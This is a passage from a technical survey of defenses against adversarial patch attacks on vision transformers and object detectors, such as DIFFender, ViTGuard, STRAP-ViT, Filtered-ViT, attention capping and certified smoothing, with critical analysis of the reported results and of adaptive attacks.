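4. Smooth and slightly enlarge the mask.
5. Run the full diffusion process to repaint the masked region.

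DIFFender can tune its prompts with only eight attacked images. Repainting the masked region is the slow step, but DIFFender does it only if it finds a patch. Repainting also improves accuracy, since a patch may hide something important. Filling the mask with zeros instead of repainting it lowered clean accuracy on Swin-S, a small Swin transformer, from 93.8% to 88.7%.

### Results on vision transformers

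Kang and colleagues tested several of these defenses on Swin-S, and also tested DIFFender on ViT-B/16. They used 512 ImageNet photographs that the undefended model classified correctly, so its clean accuracy is 100%. The AdvP and LaVAN attacks optimize a patch at a random position for 100 steps, using approximate gradients through the defense. The RHDE attack searches for the most harmful place to put a realistic sticker. The Feature Norm Clipping (FNC) defense limits the size of the features inside the network.

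| Accuracy (%) | Clean | AdvP | LaVAN | RHDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-S, no defense | 100.0 | 1.6 | 3.5 | 51.6 |
| Swin-S with FNC | 91.8 | 6.3 | 7.4 | 63.7 |
| Swin-S with LGS | 89.8 | 65.6 | 59.8 | 69.1 |
| Swin-S with Jedi | 93.4 | 89.1 | 12.1 | 67.6 |
| Swin-S with SAC | 93.6 | 92.8 | 84.6 | 54.9 |
| Swin-S with DIFFender | 93.8 | 94.5 | 85.9 | 70.3 |
| ViT-B/16, no defense | 100.0 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 52.0 |
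| ViT-B/16 with DIFFender | 91.0 | 88.3 | 85.2 | 68.0 |

Defenses that work on pixels transfer to transformers much better than FNC, which depends on the internals of a convolutional network. Under AdvP, FNC kept 61.3% accuracy on the convolutional model Inception-V3 but only 6.3% on the transformer Swin-S.

The highest figures probably overstate robustness. With DIFFender, Swin-S was slightly more accurate under AdvP than on clean images. The difference is about four photographs and DIFFender's output is partly random, so it may be chance, but an attack that does no measurable harm can't have come close to the worst case. The LGS results also raise doubt. LGS kept 55.5% accuracy on Inception-V3 under AdvP in these tests, although Chiang and colleagues had already reduced its accuracy to 14% or less. The two studies used different patches and images, but Chiang's team also computed gradients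 directly through the smoothing step, while Kang's team used an approximation.

ViTGuard takes its cue from the transformer itself. Sun, Nwodo and colleagues (2024), in *ViTGuard*, use a masked autoencoder, a transformer trained on clean images to fill in missing squares. It hides a random half of the squares and predicts them from the rest, then does the same for the other half, so that the whole image $x$ has a reconstruction $\tilde x$. ViTGuard runs the classifier on both images and compares them at a chosen layer $l$:

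$$d_{\text{attn}} = \lVert a_l(x)-a_l(\tilde x)\rVert_2, \qquad d_{\text{cls}} = \lVert c_l(x)-c_l(\tilde x)\rVert_2 .$$

$c_l$ is the class token, and $a_l$ is its attention to each square, accumulated over the layers up to $l$. If either distance exceeds its threshold, ViTGuard rejects the image without classifying it, so an attacker who only wants to stop the system from working can do so by triggering a rejection.

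Sun and colleagues tested ViTGuard on ViT-Base models attacked with Patch-Fool. With thresholds that reject 1% of clean images, it caught 99.7% of successful attacks on CIFAR-10 and 93.4% on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. On a model that divides images into 32-pixel squares, the Tiny-ImageNet figure dropped to 71.8%. The attention distance usually detects patches better than the class-token distance, but not in every architecture. On CaiT, a ViT variant that adds the class token only in its last layers, the attention distance scored 0.69 and the class-token distance 0.90, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

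Sun and colleagues also compared ViTGuard with ARMRO, which masks the squares that receive the most attention and then classifies the image. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, fewer than 1% of attacks evaded ViTGuard, while between 3.9% and 9.8% succeeded against ARMRO. The comparison favors ViTGuard because it only has to detect an attack, while ARMRO has to recover the correct label. ViTGuard also takes much more computation. Its autoencoder takes 2.4 ms on average, compared with 0.2 ms for the classifier, and the classifier has to run a second time on the reconstruction.

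PatchBlock is designed for small devices such as cameras and robots. It divides the image into 50-pixel windows and computes each window's mutual information with its neighbors. An isolation forest then finds the outliers. This is a set of decision trees that split the data repeatedly, and unusual windows end up alone after few splits. PatchBlock compresses the outlying windows with singular value decomposition, which keeps 85 to 90% of their information and discards the rest, and puts them back in the image. (STRAP-ViT alters tokens instead of pixels.)

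Against a universal patch of the kind Brown and colleagues introduced, ViT-16's accuracy was 0% without a defense and 77.9% with PatchBlock. The reported clean accuracy of 83.85% appears to be for the undefended model, so PatchBlock's effect on accuracy for unattacked images is unclear. PatchBlock runs on the CPU while the classifier runs on the GPU. On a laptop, PatchBlock took 73 ms per image and the ViT took 23 ms. On the Jetson Orin Nano, a small embedded computer, PatchBlock took 316 ms and the ViT took 92 ms. In the same comparison, Jedi took 1.13 seconds per image and used about three times as much energy as PatchBlock.

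The ViT-16 result under LaVAN looks wrong, because the model scored 73.1% and 72.9% on two devices but 83.2% on the third. Chattopadhyay and colleagues attribute differences between devices to the random choice of 1,000 test images, but they estimate that this accounts for only about one percentage point. They report no attack designed to evade PatchBlock.

### A common test for eleven defenses

Published results are hard to compare because each group chooses its own attacks, patch sizes and models. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested 11 defenses against 13 attacks on 11 object detectors. They created 94 types of patch and pasted them into 94,000 images. The detectors had to find people in a scene rather than label a whole image, and most of them are convolutional. The only transformer, DDETR, isn't a close match for a ViT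 because detectors of its family usually extract features with a convolutional network before applying attention.

The main measure is average precision (AP), which combines the share of people found with the share of detections that are correct. The table below gives each defense's mean AP across attacks and its AP under the most harmful one. It leaves out the benchmark's two certified defenses, which Zheng and colleagues tested separately, and includes three defenses not yet described. Adyolo and NAPGuard are networks trained to detect patches, and Zmask uses unusually strong activations inside the model to find them.

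| Person AP (%) | Mean, all detectors | Lowest, all detectors | Mean, DDETR | Lowest, DDETR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 30.74 | – | 4.56 | – |
| DIFFender | 56.23 | 11.98 | 36.78 | 11.98 |
| Zmask | 56.71 | 6.43 | 30.73 | 6.43 |
| Jedi | 58.85 | 18.96 | 37.75 | 18.96 |
| SAC | 60.88 | 20.62 | 46.33 | 20.62 |
| Adyolo | 63.12 | 26.59 | 42.38 | 26.59 |
| LGS | 71.58 | 29.55 | 58.52 | 29.55 |
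| NAPGuard | 75.94 | 46.93 | 57.75 | 46.93 |
| PAD | 76.12 | 40.99 | 66.88 | 53.67 |
| NutNet | 76.53 | 55.79 | 66.56 | 55.79 |

Without a defense, DDETR was the most vulnerable detector. Every defense except PAD also had its lowest result on DDETR; PAD did worst on CenterNet, a convolutional detector. DDETR is only one transformer, so it can't establish a general rule, but these results give no reason to assume that averages over convolutional models apply to transformers.

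When an attacker can choose among attacks, a defense's lowest value matters more than its mean. The means of NutNet, PAD and NAPGuard are within one point of each other, but their lowest values differ by up to 15. NutNet is also much faster than PAD, taking 71 ms per image compared with about 30 seconds. SAC is the fastest at 44 ms. Masking can also make detection worse. On YOLOv7, a fairly robust detector, mean AP under attack was 63.66% with NutNet and 65.14% without any defense.

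DIFFender did far worse on this benchmark than on ImageNet photographs, and Jedi's average is also low. In a scene with several people, a misplaced mask can hide a person, while a classifier may tolerate losing some background. The ImageNet tests are therefore a better guide than the benchmark to how these methods perform on a ViT classifier, even though they were smaller and probably used weaker attacks.

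More accurate masks don't always stop more attacks. NAPGuard's masks matched the true patch areas best by a wide margin, but fewer attacks succeeded against NutNet, whose masks were only average. One plausible reason is that covering part of a patch often breaks its pattern, while mistakenly covering part of a person can make the object detector miss them. PAD tends to mask too much background. In photographs of printed patches, it sometimes mistook people for patches and did worse than several defenses it had outperformed on digital images.

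### Natural-looking patches and retraining

Some attacks use generative models to make patches that look like ordinary pictures, such as a dog or a cartoon. Defenses improved AP much less against these than against noise-like patches. Against GNAP, one such attack, PAD raised AP by 9.7 points and NutNet by 7.0, while SAC did not raise it and DIFFender lowered it by 6.0. Against T-SEA, which makes noise-like patches, PAD raised AP by 37.0 points and NutNet by 31.5.

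Natural-looking patches are still no more dangerous than noise-like ones, because they do less damage to begin with. Without a defense, AP was 73.5% under GNAP and 71.2% under DM-NAP, both natural-looking attacks, compared with 36.6% under the noise-like T-SEA. With PAD, AP was 83.2% under GNAP and 73.6% under T-SEA. Making a patch look natural removes much of its effect, so a defender loses more by missing a noise-like patch.

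Zheng and colleagues found little difference between natural-looking and noise-like patches in how many fine, rapid pixel changes they contain. Many detectors rely on these changes, and researchers had usually assumed that natural-looking patches are hard to detect because they have fewer of them. Zheng and colleagues then compared the features that an image-recognition network extracts from each patch. The noise-like patches were similar to one another, while the natural-looking ones differed more from them. The researchers concluded that the defenses fail because natural-looking patches fall outside the distribution the defenses are built to recognize. That explanation fits trained detectors such as SAC well but is less convincing for LGS, which has no training distribution.

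If the explanation is right, more varied training data should help. Zheng and colleagues retrained SAC, Adyolo and NAPGuard on their own collection and tested them on seven attacks, two of which were absent from the training data. Scores rose by an average of 15.09 points overall, about 10 points on the five attacks in the training data and about 29 on the two new ones. But the gains on new attacks varied widely. Under AdvCloak, SAC's score rose from 4.2% to 71.3%, while Adyolo's rose only from 18.3% to 22.4%.

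Retraining makes a patch detector depend on a collection of known attacks, as adversarial training does. Updating the detector takes less compute than adversarial training because the developer retrains only the component that finds patches and can leave a large ViT unchanged.

### Attackers who know the detector

The main benchmark used patches optimized against each undefended object detector. Chiang and colleagues had shown in 2020 that such tests can be misleading. They attacked ImageNet classifiers protected by LGS or digital watermarking, first ignoring the defense and then including it in the optimization.

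| Accuracy (%) by patch size in pixels | 42 × 42 | 52 × 52 | 60 × 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LGS, attack ignores it | 78 | 75 | 71 |
| LGS, attack includes it | 14 | 5 | 3 |
| Digital watermarking, attack ignores it | 56 | 49 | 45 |
| Digital watermarking, attack includes it | 13 | 8 | 5 |

The attacker could only place patches in the corners, which weakened the attack. LGS contains windows and thresholds that have no useful gradient, but its smoothing formula provided enough of one to guide the attack. For digital watermarking, Chiang and colleagues used backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which runs the defense normally to compute the output but calculates gradients as if the non-differentiable step returned its input unchanged. The resulting gradient is inexact but good enough to guide the attack. The LGS paper had claimed resistance to BPDA, so one failed adaptive attack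 was not enough to show that the defense was robust.

BPDA comes from Athalye, Carlini and Wagner's *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018). A defense obfuscates gradients when it deprives the attacker of a useful gradient without removing the inputs that fool the model. Gradient-based attacks then fail, and the model looks more robust than it is. If the defense is random, attackers usually average gradients over many runs. Kang and colleagues applied both BPDA and averaging to DIFFender.

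Zheng and colleagues' adaptive attacks easily bypassed SAC but left PAD largely unaffected. *Segment and Complete* instead reports that SAC is robust even under strong adaptive attacks. Both findings can be accurate if the benchmark's attack was stronger. NutNet, the best defense in the ordinary test, resisted adaptive attacks less well than DIFFender.

Zheng and colleagues attribute PAD's resistance to SAM's complexity and the use of semantic differences, which make it difficult to optimize gradients through the defense. This should worry a potential user, because an optimizer may fail under those conditions even if a successful patch exists. The main experiments in *PAD* don't address this concern, since they use existing attacks that were not designed against the defense.

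Judging from the algorithm, an attacker could get around the problem in several ways. One is to optimize the patch to score low in PAD's first two maps, which doesn't require gradients through SAM. In a digital attack, the attacker could also give the patch the same compression quality as the photograph, which would remove one of the two cues. A third option is to design the patch so that SAM joins it to a larger object, because PAD doesn't mask the combined region if less than half of it scores high. Any of these attacks might fail. PAD has not yet been broken, but calling it robust would be premature until someone has seriously tried them.

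There is a better argument for some detectors. To escape detection, the attacker has to solve a constrained problem:

$$\max_p\; L\big(f(x'),y\big) \quad \text{subject to } s(x') \le \tau \text{ within the patch}.$$

The constraint can only reduce the damage, and it does so substantially if a patch needs the cue to work. Zheng and colleagues argue that this is true of Jedi and Zmask, because lowering a patch's entropy, or the activations it causes, also weakens its effect on the model. Natural-looking patches do modest harm, which is consistent with this argument because having to look realistic is a similar constraint. But the strength of the argument depends on the cue, and the attack on LGS showed that patches can work without roughness. Jedi also has little accuracy to preserve on DDETR, where its mean AP is below 38% even against attackers who ignore the defense.

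Attention may be a hard cue for attackers to avoid in ViTs, since a small patch has to influence the class token somehow. ViTGuard's evidence for this is incomplete, because the attack that Sun and colleagues designed to keep both of its distances small changes the whole image slightly instead of using a patch. On CIFAR-100, this attack fooled the undefended classifier on 55.8% of images. With a 1% false alarm rate, the attack still succeeded undetected on 24.3% of images, more than two fifths of the original successes. A 5% false alarm rate reduced this to 6.7%. Sun and colleagues attribute these results partly to the random choice of masked squares, which makes the attack harder to optimize, so the same question about obfuscated gradients applies.

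Certified defenses come with proofs that also cover adaptive attacks within their threat model. PatchCleanser, for example, protects classifiers by systematically masking the image. The benchmark includes two certified defenses for object detectors. DetectorGuard raises an alarm when it finds signs of an attack. ObjectSeeker divides the image along many lines and searches the partial images, at least one of which should be free of the patch. With one T-SEA patch on YOLOv3, AP was 69.2% with ObjectSeeker, 68.5% with DetectorGuard, 87.4% with NutNet and 32.2% with no defense.

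Zheng and colleagues take this as a sign that certified methods perform worse in practice. The comparison covers only one attack that ignored the defenses, and it doesn't account for the protection certified methods offer against attacks nobody has tried yet. The assumptions behind certified methods are a real limitation, though. ObjectSeeker requires limits on the number and size of patches, and the computation it needs grows exponentially with the number of patches. Jing and colleagues tested it on scenes with a patch on almost every visible person, which violates those limits, and it often did worse than no defense.

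## Token smoothing inside the transformer

Token smoothing passes the whole image to the classifier, unlike patch detection. It weakens tokens that look suspicious so that they carry less of the patch's effect to the class token. Some related methods instead filter pixels or limit how much attention a single token can receive.

"Smoothing" has another meaning in this field. Derandomized smoothing classifies many mostly masked copies of an image and takes a vote. *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* (Salman, Jain and colleagues, 2022) applied it to ViTs. A patch can appear in only some of the copies, so a large enough lead in the vote proves that no patch within the threat model can change the result. Altering suspicious tokens gives no such proof, and the evidence for it is accuracy under particular attacks.

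### How STRAP-ViT chooses and alters tokens

STRAP-ViT adds a step to a trained ViT, after the position embeddings and before the first attention layer. Chattopadhyay and colleagues observed that tokens overlapping a patch have higher entropy than other tokens, and took this as a sign that their values follow a different distribution. The defense processes each image as follows:

1. Convert every token except the class token into a probability vector, $p_t = \mathrm{softmax}(z_t/T)$. Here $z_t$ is the token at position $t$, and the temperature $T$ controls how even the result is.
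2. Compare $p_t$ with a reference $q_t$, the average probability vector at the same position over a set of clean images.
3. Give the token a score $s_t$ that grows with the difference.
4. Select the $K$ tokens with the highest scores.
5. Alter each selected token with a random combination of three transformations.
6. Run the rest of the network as usual.

The score is the square root of the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are:

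$$s_t = \sqrt{H\!\left(\tfrac{p_t+q_t}{2}\right)-\tfrac12 H(p_t)-\tfrac12 H(q_t)} .$$

$H$ is the entropy that Jedi also uses, here with natural logarithms. A mixture of two different distributions has more entropy than the two have on average, and the divergence is the difference. Suppose a token had two values instead of 768, with $p_t = (0.9, 0.1)$ and $q_t = (0.5, 0.5)$. The mixture $(0.7, 0.3)$ has an entropy of 0.611 and the two originals average 0.509, so the divergence is 0.102 and the score is its square root, about 0.32. Identical distributions score 0, and distributions with no overlap score 0.83, the maximum. Unlike entropy alone, the score can pick out a token with ordinary entropy if its large values are in unusual positions.

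The paper describes step 4 in two ways. In the text, STRAP-ViT selects the top $K$ tokens, with $K$ between 2 and 8, but in the pseudocode it alters every token whose score exceeds a threshold calibrated on clean images. The top-$K$ rule always alters $K$ tokens, even if there is no patch. With a false-alarm rate of 1% per token, the threshold rule would alter about two of the 196 tokens in an average clean image, and it could alter many more if there is a large patch.

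Step 5 uses these transformations:

- A projection moves the token to the nearest vector whose norm is at most $r$, which limits extreme values.
- An affine contraction replaces $z$ with $Az+b$, where the matrix $A$ shrinks every vector by at least a fixed factor.
- A softmax replaces the token with 768 positive numbers that sum to 1.

For each selected token, STRAP-ViT randomly picks one, two or all three of these transformations and applies them in random order. That gives 15 possible sequences: 3 with one transformation, 6 with two and 6 with three. The numerical settings can also be random, within ranges the designer chooses.

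Some sequences have little effect on the token. STRAP-ViT applies the projection alone to one in seven selected tokens. If the projection uses the ordinary Euclidean norm, it shortens the vector without changing its direction. Each ViT layer begins with layer normalization, which rescales every token to a standard size, so the first layer would compute almost the same query, key and value from the shortened token as from the original.

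STRAP-ViT adds very little computation. Scoring involves about 150,000 numbers, while one forward pass of ViT-Base takes roughly 17 billion multiplications. Chattopadhyay and colleagues estimate that the computation for the affine step grows in proportion to the token's length, but this is true only if $A$ has a simple form, such as a diagonal matrix. A full matrix needs about 590,000 multiplications per token, which is still negligible. STRAP-ViT requires no training, but it does need reference distributions computed from clean images.

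### Results on ImageNet and what two tokens can cover

Chattopadhyay and colleagues tested STRAP-ViT on ViT-B/16 against several existing attacks, including GDPA, which generates patches with a neural network, and RP2, which places several patches in one image.

| ImageNet accuracy (%) | No defense | STRAP-ViT |
|---|---|---|
| No patch | 80.5 | 80.1 |
| Adversarial Patch, 40 × 40 pixels | 3.6 | 78.8 |
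| Adversarial Patch, 50 × 50 | 1.2 | 78.3 |
| LaVAN, 40 × 40 | 7.4 | 79.2 |
| LaVAN, 50 × 50 | 0.3 | 78.5 |
| GDPA, 40 × 40 | 31.9 | 77.2 |
| GDPA, 50 × 50 | 12.9 | 76.1 |
| RP2, five patches of 25 × 25 | 3.1 | 73.4 |

STRAP-ViT restores accuracy under attack by a 40 by 40 patch, of the kind Brown and colleagues introduced, to within 1.7 points of the undefended model's accuracy on clean images. It lowers accuracy on clean images by 0.4 points. It also performs best in the paper's own comparison of defenses, which mixes two patch sizes. If these figures hold up, no detector covered so far offers comparable protection with so little computation.

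However, the stated explanation for this success doesn't fit the numbers. Chattopadhyay and colleagues say the defense works when the altered tokens cover at least half of the patch, and their illustration alters two tokens ($K=2$). In a 224 by 224 image, two tokens of 16 by 16 pixels can cover at most 32% of a 40 by 40 patch and 20% of a 50 by 50 patch. Covering half would take at least four tokens for the smaller patch and five for the larger. The paper states $K$ for the multiple-patch tests, where it is 4 or 8, but not for each single-patch result.

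A 40 by 40 patch touches at least nine tokens, so if the defense alters two, at least seven still contain the attacker's pixels. Gu and colleagues fooled DeiT-small on most images with only one or two carefully crafted squares. The patches in the STRAP-ViT tests may have failed because their pattern worked only as a whole. An attacker who expects to lose two tokens could design the others to work without them.

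There are also problems in the tables. The rows for two, three and four patches match the rows for the three GDPA patch sizes in every figure, with and without the defense, on both ImageNet and Caltech-101 (photographs of objects in 101 categories). Only the five-patch row provides separate figures for multiple patches. In the results for DINOv2, another ViT, one top-5 accuracy is 100.3%, which is impossible. (Top-5 accuracy counts an image as correct if the right label is among the model's five most probable answers.)

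Other figures are possible but odd. With STRAP-ViT on Caltech-101, ViT-B/16 scored 88.6% on clean images and slightly more, between 88.8% and 89.4%, under GDPA. As with DIFFender, this suggests a weak attack. STRAP-ViT also raised DINOv2's clean accuracy on ImageNet from 83.8% to 86.0% but lowered its top-5 accuracy from 99.3% to 97.3%. The results need independent replication before anyone relies on them, though these problems don't show that the defense fails.

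### The adaptive attack on STRAP-ViT

Chattopadhyay and colleagues also tested their defense against an adaptive attack. The attack keeps the patch's divergence score below the highest score of any token in the clean image and trains the patch to withstand all three transformations. They report that the attack reduced accuracy by no more than 15% compared with the clean baseline. If they mean percentage points, accuracy on ImageNet would still be at least 65.5%.

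That would be a good result against a strong attack, but readers can't judge the attack's strength from the description. It omits the number of optimization steps, the number of random restarts and how many random combinations the attack averaged over at each step. It also omits the model, dataset and patch size for the 15% figure. Lovisotto and colleagues, by contrast, report their number of steps and a step size that starts at 8/255 and shrinks along a cosine curve, so others can repeat or extend their attack.

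The missing information about averaging matters especially because the defense is random. An attacker can average gradients over many draws, as with other random defenses, which weakens Chattopadhyay and colleagues' argument that random transformations prevent an attacker from making a patch immune to them. With 15 sequences per token, two tokens have only 225 combinations, so the attacker could sample the common ones many times. The scores and transformations also have usable gradients almost everywhere. Only the choice of tokens is discontinuous, and the attacker can treat it as fixed within each step.

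The limit on the patch's score doesn't match the top-$K$ rule either. With $K=2$, STRAP-ViT may still alter a patch token that scores just below the highest clean token, because that token may come second. The limit is also stricter than necessary, because the attacker doesn't need to hide every patch token. An aligned 40 by 40 patch fully covers four tokens and partly covers at least five more. The attacker could fill two of the partly covered tokens with conspicuous noise to take up both places in the selection, and use the four complete tokens for the attack. These decoys wouldn't work against a threshold, which alters every token that scores above it. Nobody has reported trying this attack, so its success is uncertain, but it is a more natural test of the top-$K$ version than the one in the paper.

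### Median filtering before the vote

*Filtered-ViT* (Khanal, Faid and Narayan, 2025) combines both kinds of smoothing. It filters the pixels, makes masked copies of the filtered image, and then classifies the copies with a ViT. The filter is based on the median, which is less sensitive to extreme values than the mean. If five neighboring pixels have brightness values of 10, 10, 11, 12 and 255, their mean is about 60 but their median is 11.

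A color pixel has three values, so the filter looks for the color $z$ with the smallest weighted distance to all pixels $x_j$ in a window $W_s(i)$ around pixel $i$:

$$\hat x_i^{(s)} = \arg\min_z \sum_{j\in W_s(i)} w_{ij}\,\lVert z-x_j\rVert_2 .$$

The weight $w_{ij}$ is larger when pixel $j$ is close to pixel $i$ and similar to it in color. It also includes the factor $1+\lambda a_j$, where $a_j$ is an attention score and $\lambda$ sets its influence. The filter repeats the calculation with windows 3, 5 and 7 pixels wide and averages the three results, giving more weight to the window whose pixels are closest in value to its median.

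In the tests, Khanal and colleagues compared Filtered-ViT with Smoothed-ViT, the system from Salman's paper, which votes over masked copies without filtering them.

| ImageNet accuracy (%) | Filtered-ViT robust | Filtered-ViT clean | Smoothed-ViT robust | Smoothed-ViT clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One patch, 1% of the image | 53.2 | 85.1 | 43.8 | 77.8 |
| Two patches, 1% each | 51.9 | 84.2 | 42.5 | 76.6 |
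| Four patches, 1% each | 46.3 | 79.8 | 31.2 | 63.3 |
| One patch, 2% | 46.7 | 77.4 | 40.1 | 74.3 |
| One patch, 4% | 36.7 | 67.5 | 35.3 | 64.7 |

The filter's advantage depends on how the attacker divides the patch area. Filtered-ViT leads by 15.1 points under four 1% patches, but by only 1.4 under a single 4% patch. The filter's small windows probably explain the difference. Where even the largest window lies entirely inside a patch, the filter only replaces some of the attacker's colors with others. In a 224 by 224 image, this happens for just over half of the pixels in a 1% patch, which is about 22 pixels wide, and for 75% of those in a 4% patch, which is about 45 pixels wide.

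An attacker who knew about the filter could exploit this with flat areas wider than 7 pixels, which a median filter leaves largely intact. The attention factor may also help the attacker, since it gives more weight to pixels that attract attention, and patches on ViTs work by attracting it. But removing this factor lowered robust accuracy by 3.4 points in the tests.

Khanal and colleagues placed LaVAN patches in the corners of the image. The attack they report was not adaptive, since their description of it includes no step that optimizes a patch through the filter. The 46.3% is therefore accuracy under a fairly weak attack, and a patch designed for the filter could well reduce it.

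The 46.3% robust accuracy is unproven, although its formula borrows a condition from certification. The true class must lead the vote by more than $2\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the number of masked copies that a patch can touch, because each touched copy can take one vote from the leader and give one to a rival. But four patches may touch up to four times as many copies as one. The filter also spreads a patch's influence up to 3 pixels beyond its edge, and the attention scores could spread it anywhere in the image. A proof would have to account for all of these effects.

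The clean accuracy figures also need caution. They range from 67.5% to 85.1% depending on the patches in the attack, but a fixed model has only one clean accuracy because clean images contain no patches. Khanal and colleagues define clean accuracy for an image as the share of its masked copies that the model classifies correctly, so their figures may not be comparable with the usual ones. Their explanation of the results also refers to suppressing tokens according to a von Mises–Fisher distribution, which describes directions in space, but the published algorithm has no such step.

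Filtering may be more useful against accidental disturbances, which don't adapt. On a chest X-ray with a pacemaker, an ordinary ViT reported a lung mass in 74% of trials and Filtered-ViT in 36%. On a brain scan with an imaging artifact, the rate of false findings fell from 85% to 58%. Each result comes from a single image, so these examples don't show how often filtering works.

### Limiting attention itself

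STRAP-ViT and Filtered-ViT have to pick out or weaken the patch's content. Another approach limits how much any token can influence the others, whether or not it looks suspicious. An early example is Mu and Wagner's *Defending against Adversarial Patches with Robust Self-Attention* (2021). In the same year, Gu and colleagues proposed Smoothed Attention, which divides every attention score by a temperature $T$ greater than 1 before the softmax. With $T=2$, a key whose score is 10 above the others receives 43% of the weight instead of 99%. Every temperature they tried made ViTs more robust, and clean accuracy rarely fell. The gain on Swin was tiny, as one would expect from a network whose local windows already restrict attention. But dividing the scores doesn't cap a token's weight, so an attacker who can raise the lead from 10 to 20 gets the 99% back.

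Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Semantic Segmentation against Patch-based Attack via Attention Refinement*, introduced a limit that holds however high the attacker pushes the score. Their Robust Attention Mechanism squeezes each score $Z$ into a fixed range before the softmax:

$$Z' = \frac12\left(\frac{Z}{1+|Z|}+1\right)\ln\!\left((N-1)\frac{c}{1-c}\right),$$

where $N$ is the number of tokens and $c$ is the largest weight that one token may receive. The fraction lies between −1 and 1, so $Z'$ lies between 0 and the logarithm. A token gets the most weight when its own $Z'$ is at the top of the range and all the others are at 0. Its weight is then

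$$\frac{(N-1)\frac{c}{1-c}}{(N-1)\frac{c}{1-c}+(N-1)} = c .$$

Yuan and colleagues set $c$ to 0.3. In a classifier with 197 tokens, the top of the range would be $\ln 84$, or about 4.4, and the largest possible weight would be 84/(84 + 196) = 30%.

The limit applies to each token, but a patch usually covers several. In the worst case, $n$ tokens under the patch together receive $84n/(84n+197-n)$ of the attention, which is 64% for four tokens and 80% for nine. The usual share should be lower, because the attacker can't directly change the clean tokens' keys in the first layer. If the clean tokens all have scores near zero, one patch token gets about 4.5% and nine get about 31%. The limit also doesn't restrict the value vectors that the attention weights multiply. It reduces a patch's influence but doesn't guarantee that the model's prediction stays the same.

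Yuan and colleagues tested this on semantic segmentation, in which a model labels every pixel of an image, rather than on classification. They used patches of 150 by 150 pixels. In the main attack, the attacker tries to make the model replace each class in the image with a particular wrong one. Mean intersection over union (mIoU) measures how well two sets of pixel labels overlap. In the table, a higher clean figure means better segmentation, while a higher attack figure means the output is closer to what the attacker wanted.

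| mIoU (%) | Clean, no defense | Clean, temperature | Clean, Yuan's method | Attack, no defense | Attack, temperature | Attack, Yuan's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segmenter with ViT | 49.66 | 44.83 | 49.11 | 70.41 | 57.01 | 53.76 |
| UPerNet with DeiT | 45.37 | 44.14 | 44.65 | 79.16 | 75.09 | 51.70 |
| UPerNet with Swin | 47.56 | 47.38 | 46.81 | 22.75 | 18.04 | 14.31 |

Capping attention works better than temperature scaling on all three models and lowers clean mIoU by less than one point, but the attacker still keeps a lot of control. With the defense, the DeiT model's output under attack scores 51.70% against the attacker's target, while its output on clean images scores only 44.65% against the correct labels. The comparison is rough because the two figures average over different classes.

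The protection also weakens as the patch grows. On SegFormer, another transformer, the method reduced the match with the attacker's target by more than half for patches of 100 by 100 pixels, from 31.69% to 13.65%, but by less than a quarter for patches of 175 by 175 pixels, from 55.55% to 42.74%. This would be expected from a cap on single tokens, because a larger patch has more tokens that can each draw their maximum weight.

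Yuan's method also includes dropout, which randomly sets half of the attention weights to zero, even during inference, but it contributes little. On SegFormer, the match with the attacker's target was 49.32% without a defense, 46.77% with dropout alone, 34.11% with the cap alone and 33.72% with both. The cap isn't random, so most of the measured protection doesn't depend on randomness that an attacker could average away.

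The cap could still make gradient attacks look weaker than they are. At a score of 10, the squeezing function has a slope of about 0.02, which gives a gradient attack little guidance for raising the score further. The proved limit on each weight still holds, but the measured accuracy under attack also depends on how well the attacker uses the remaining influence. Yuan and colleagues list ten attacks in their evaluation, including Attention-Fool and a method that averages over random transformations, although their main comparison uses only DAG. The ten attacks are a broader set than either STRAP-ViT or Filtered-ViT was tested against, and would be a sensible starting point for testing an attention cap on ViT classifiers.

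## Smoothed vision transformers: certification by voting over image strips

Derandomized smoothing can prove that a patch doesn't change the model's answer, which a cap on attention can't do. In the systems described here, the model classifies masked copies of the image, each showing one narrow strip, and each classification counts as a vote. ViTs suit this method because they can skip the hidden parts of the image. The method grew out of randomized smoothing, which gives a different guarantee that is of little use against patches.

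### Why a certified radius does not cover patches

Randomized smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common label. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how much protection this gives. Let $f$ be any classifier and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the random noise added to every color value. The smoothed classifier is

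$$g(x)=\arg\max_c\; \Pr\big(f(x+\varepsilon)=c\big), \qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

Suppose $f$ returns the most common label with probability $p_A$ and every other label with probability at most $p_B$. Then $g$ returns the same label for every image whose distance from $x$ is less than

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big).$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, and the distance is Euclidean, meaning the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all color values. $R$ is the certified radius, which is about 1.28 when $\sigma=1$, $p_A=0.9$ and $p_B=0.1$. The guarantee holds because a small change to the image barely shifts the distribution of its noisy copies. The old and new distributions overlap so much that no classifier could label them very differently.

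Nobody can compute the two probabilities exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated them from 100,000 noisy copies of each image. This took 110 seconds per ImageNet image and left at most a 0.1% chance that a certificate was wrong. With pixel values from 0 to 1, their certified accuracy was 49% at a radius of 0.5 and 12% at a radius of 3.

A patch can move an image much farther than that. A 32 by 32 pixel patch contains 3,072 color values, each of which can change by up to 1, so the distance can reach $\sqrt{3072}$, or about 55. A radius of 3 covers full changes to only nine color values, or three pixels, since $\sqrt 9=3$. Adding more noise wouldn't help enough. Even if all 100,000 copies receive the same label, the radius is only about $3.8\sigma$, so a radius of 55 would require noise with a standard deviation more than 14 times the full range of pixel values, which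 would make the image unrecognizable.

A patch certificate therefore has to cover every change an attacker could make within a limited area. Chiang and colleagues produced the first one in 2020 by computing with intervals. They gave every pixel under the patch the range from 0 to 1 and every other pixel its exact value, then calculated, layer by layer, the range of values each unit of the network could take. If the lowest possible score of the true label was above the highest possible score of every other label, no patch at that position could succeed. They repeated the calculation for every position. On CIFAR-10 with a 5 by 5 patch, their best network had a certified accuracy of 30.3% and a clean accuracy of 47.8%. Such intervals tend to be much wider than the true ranges, and Chiang and colleagues thought the method was unlikely to scale to ImageNet.

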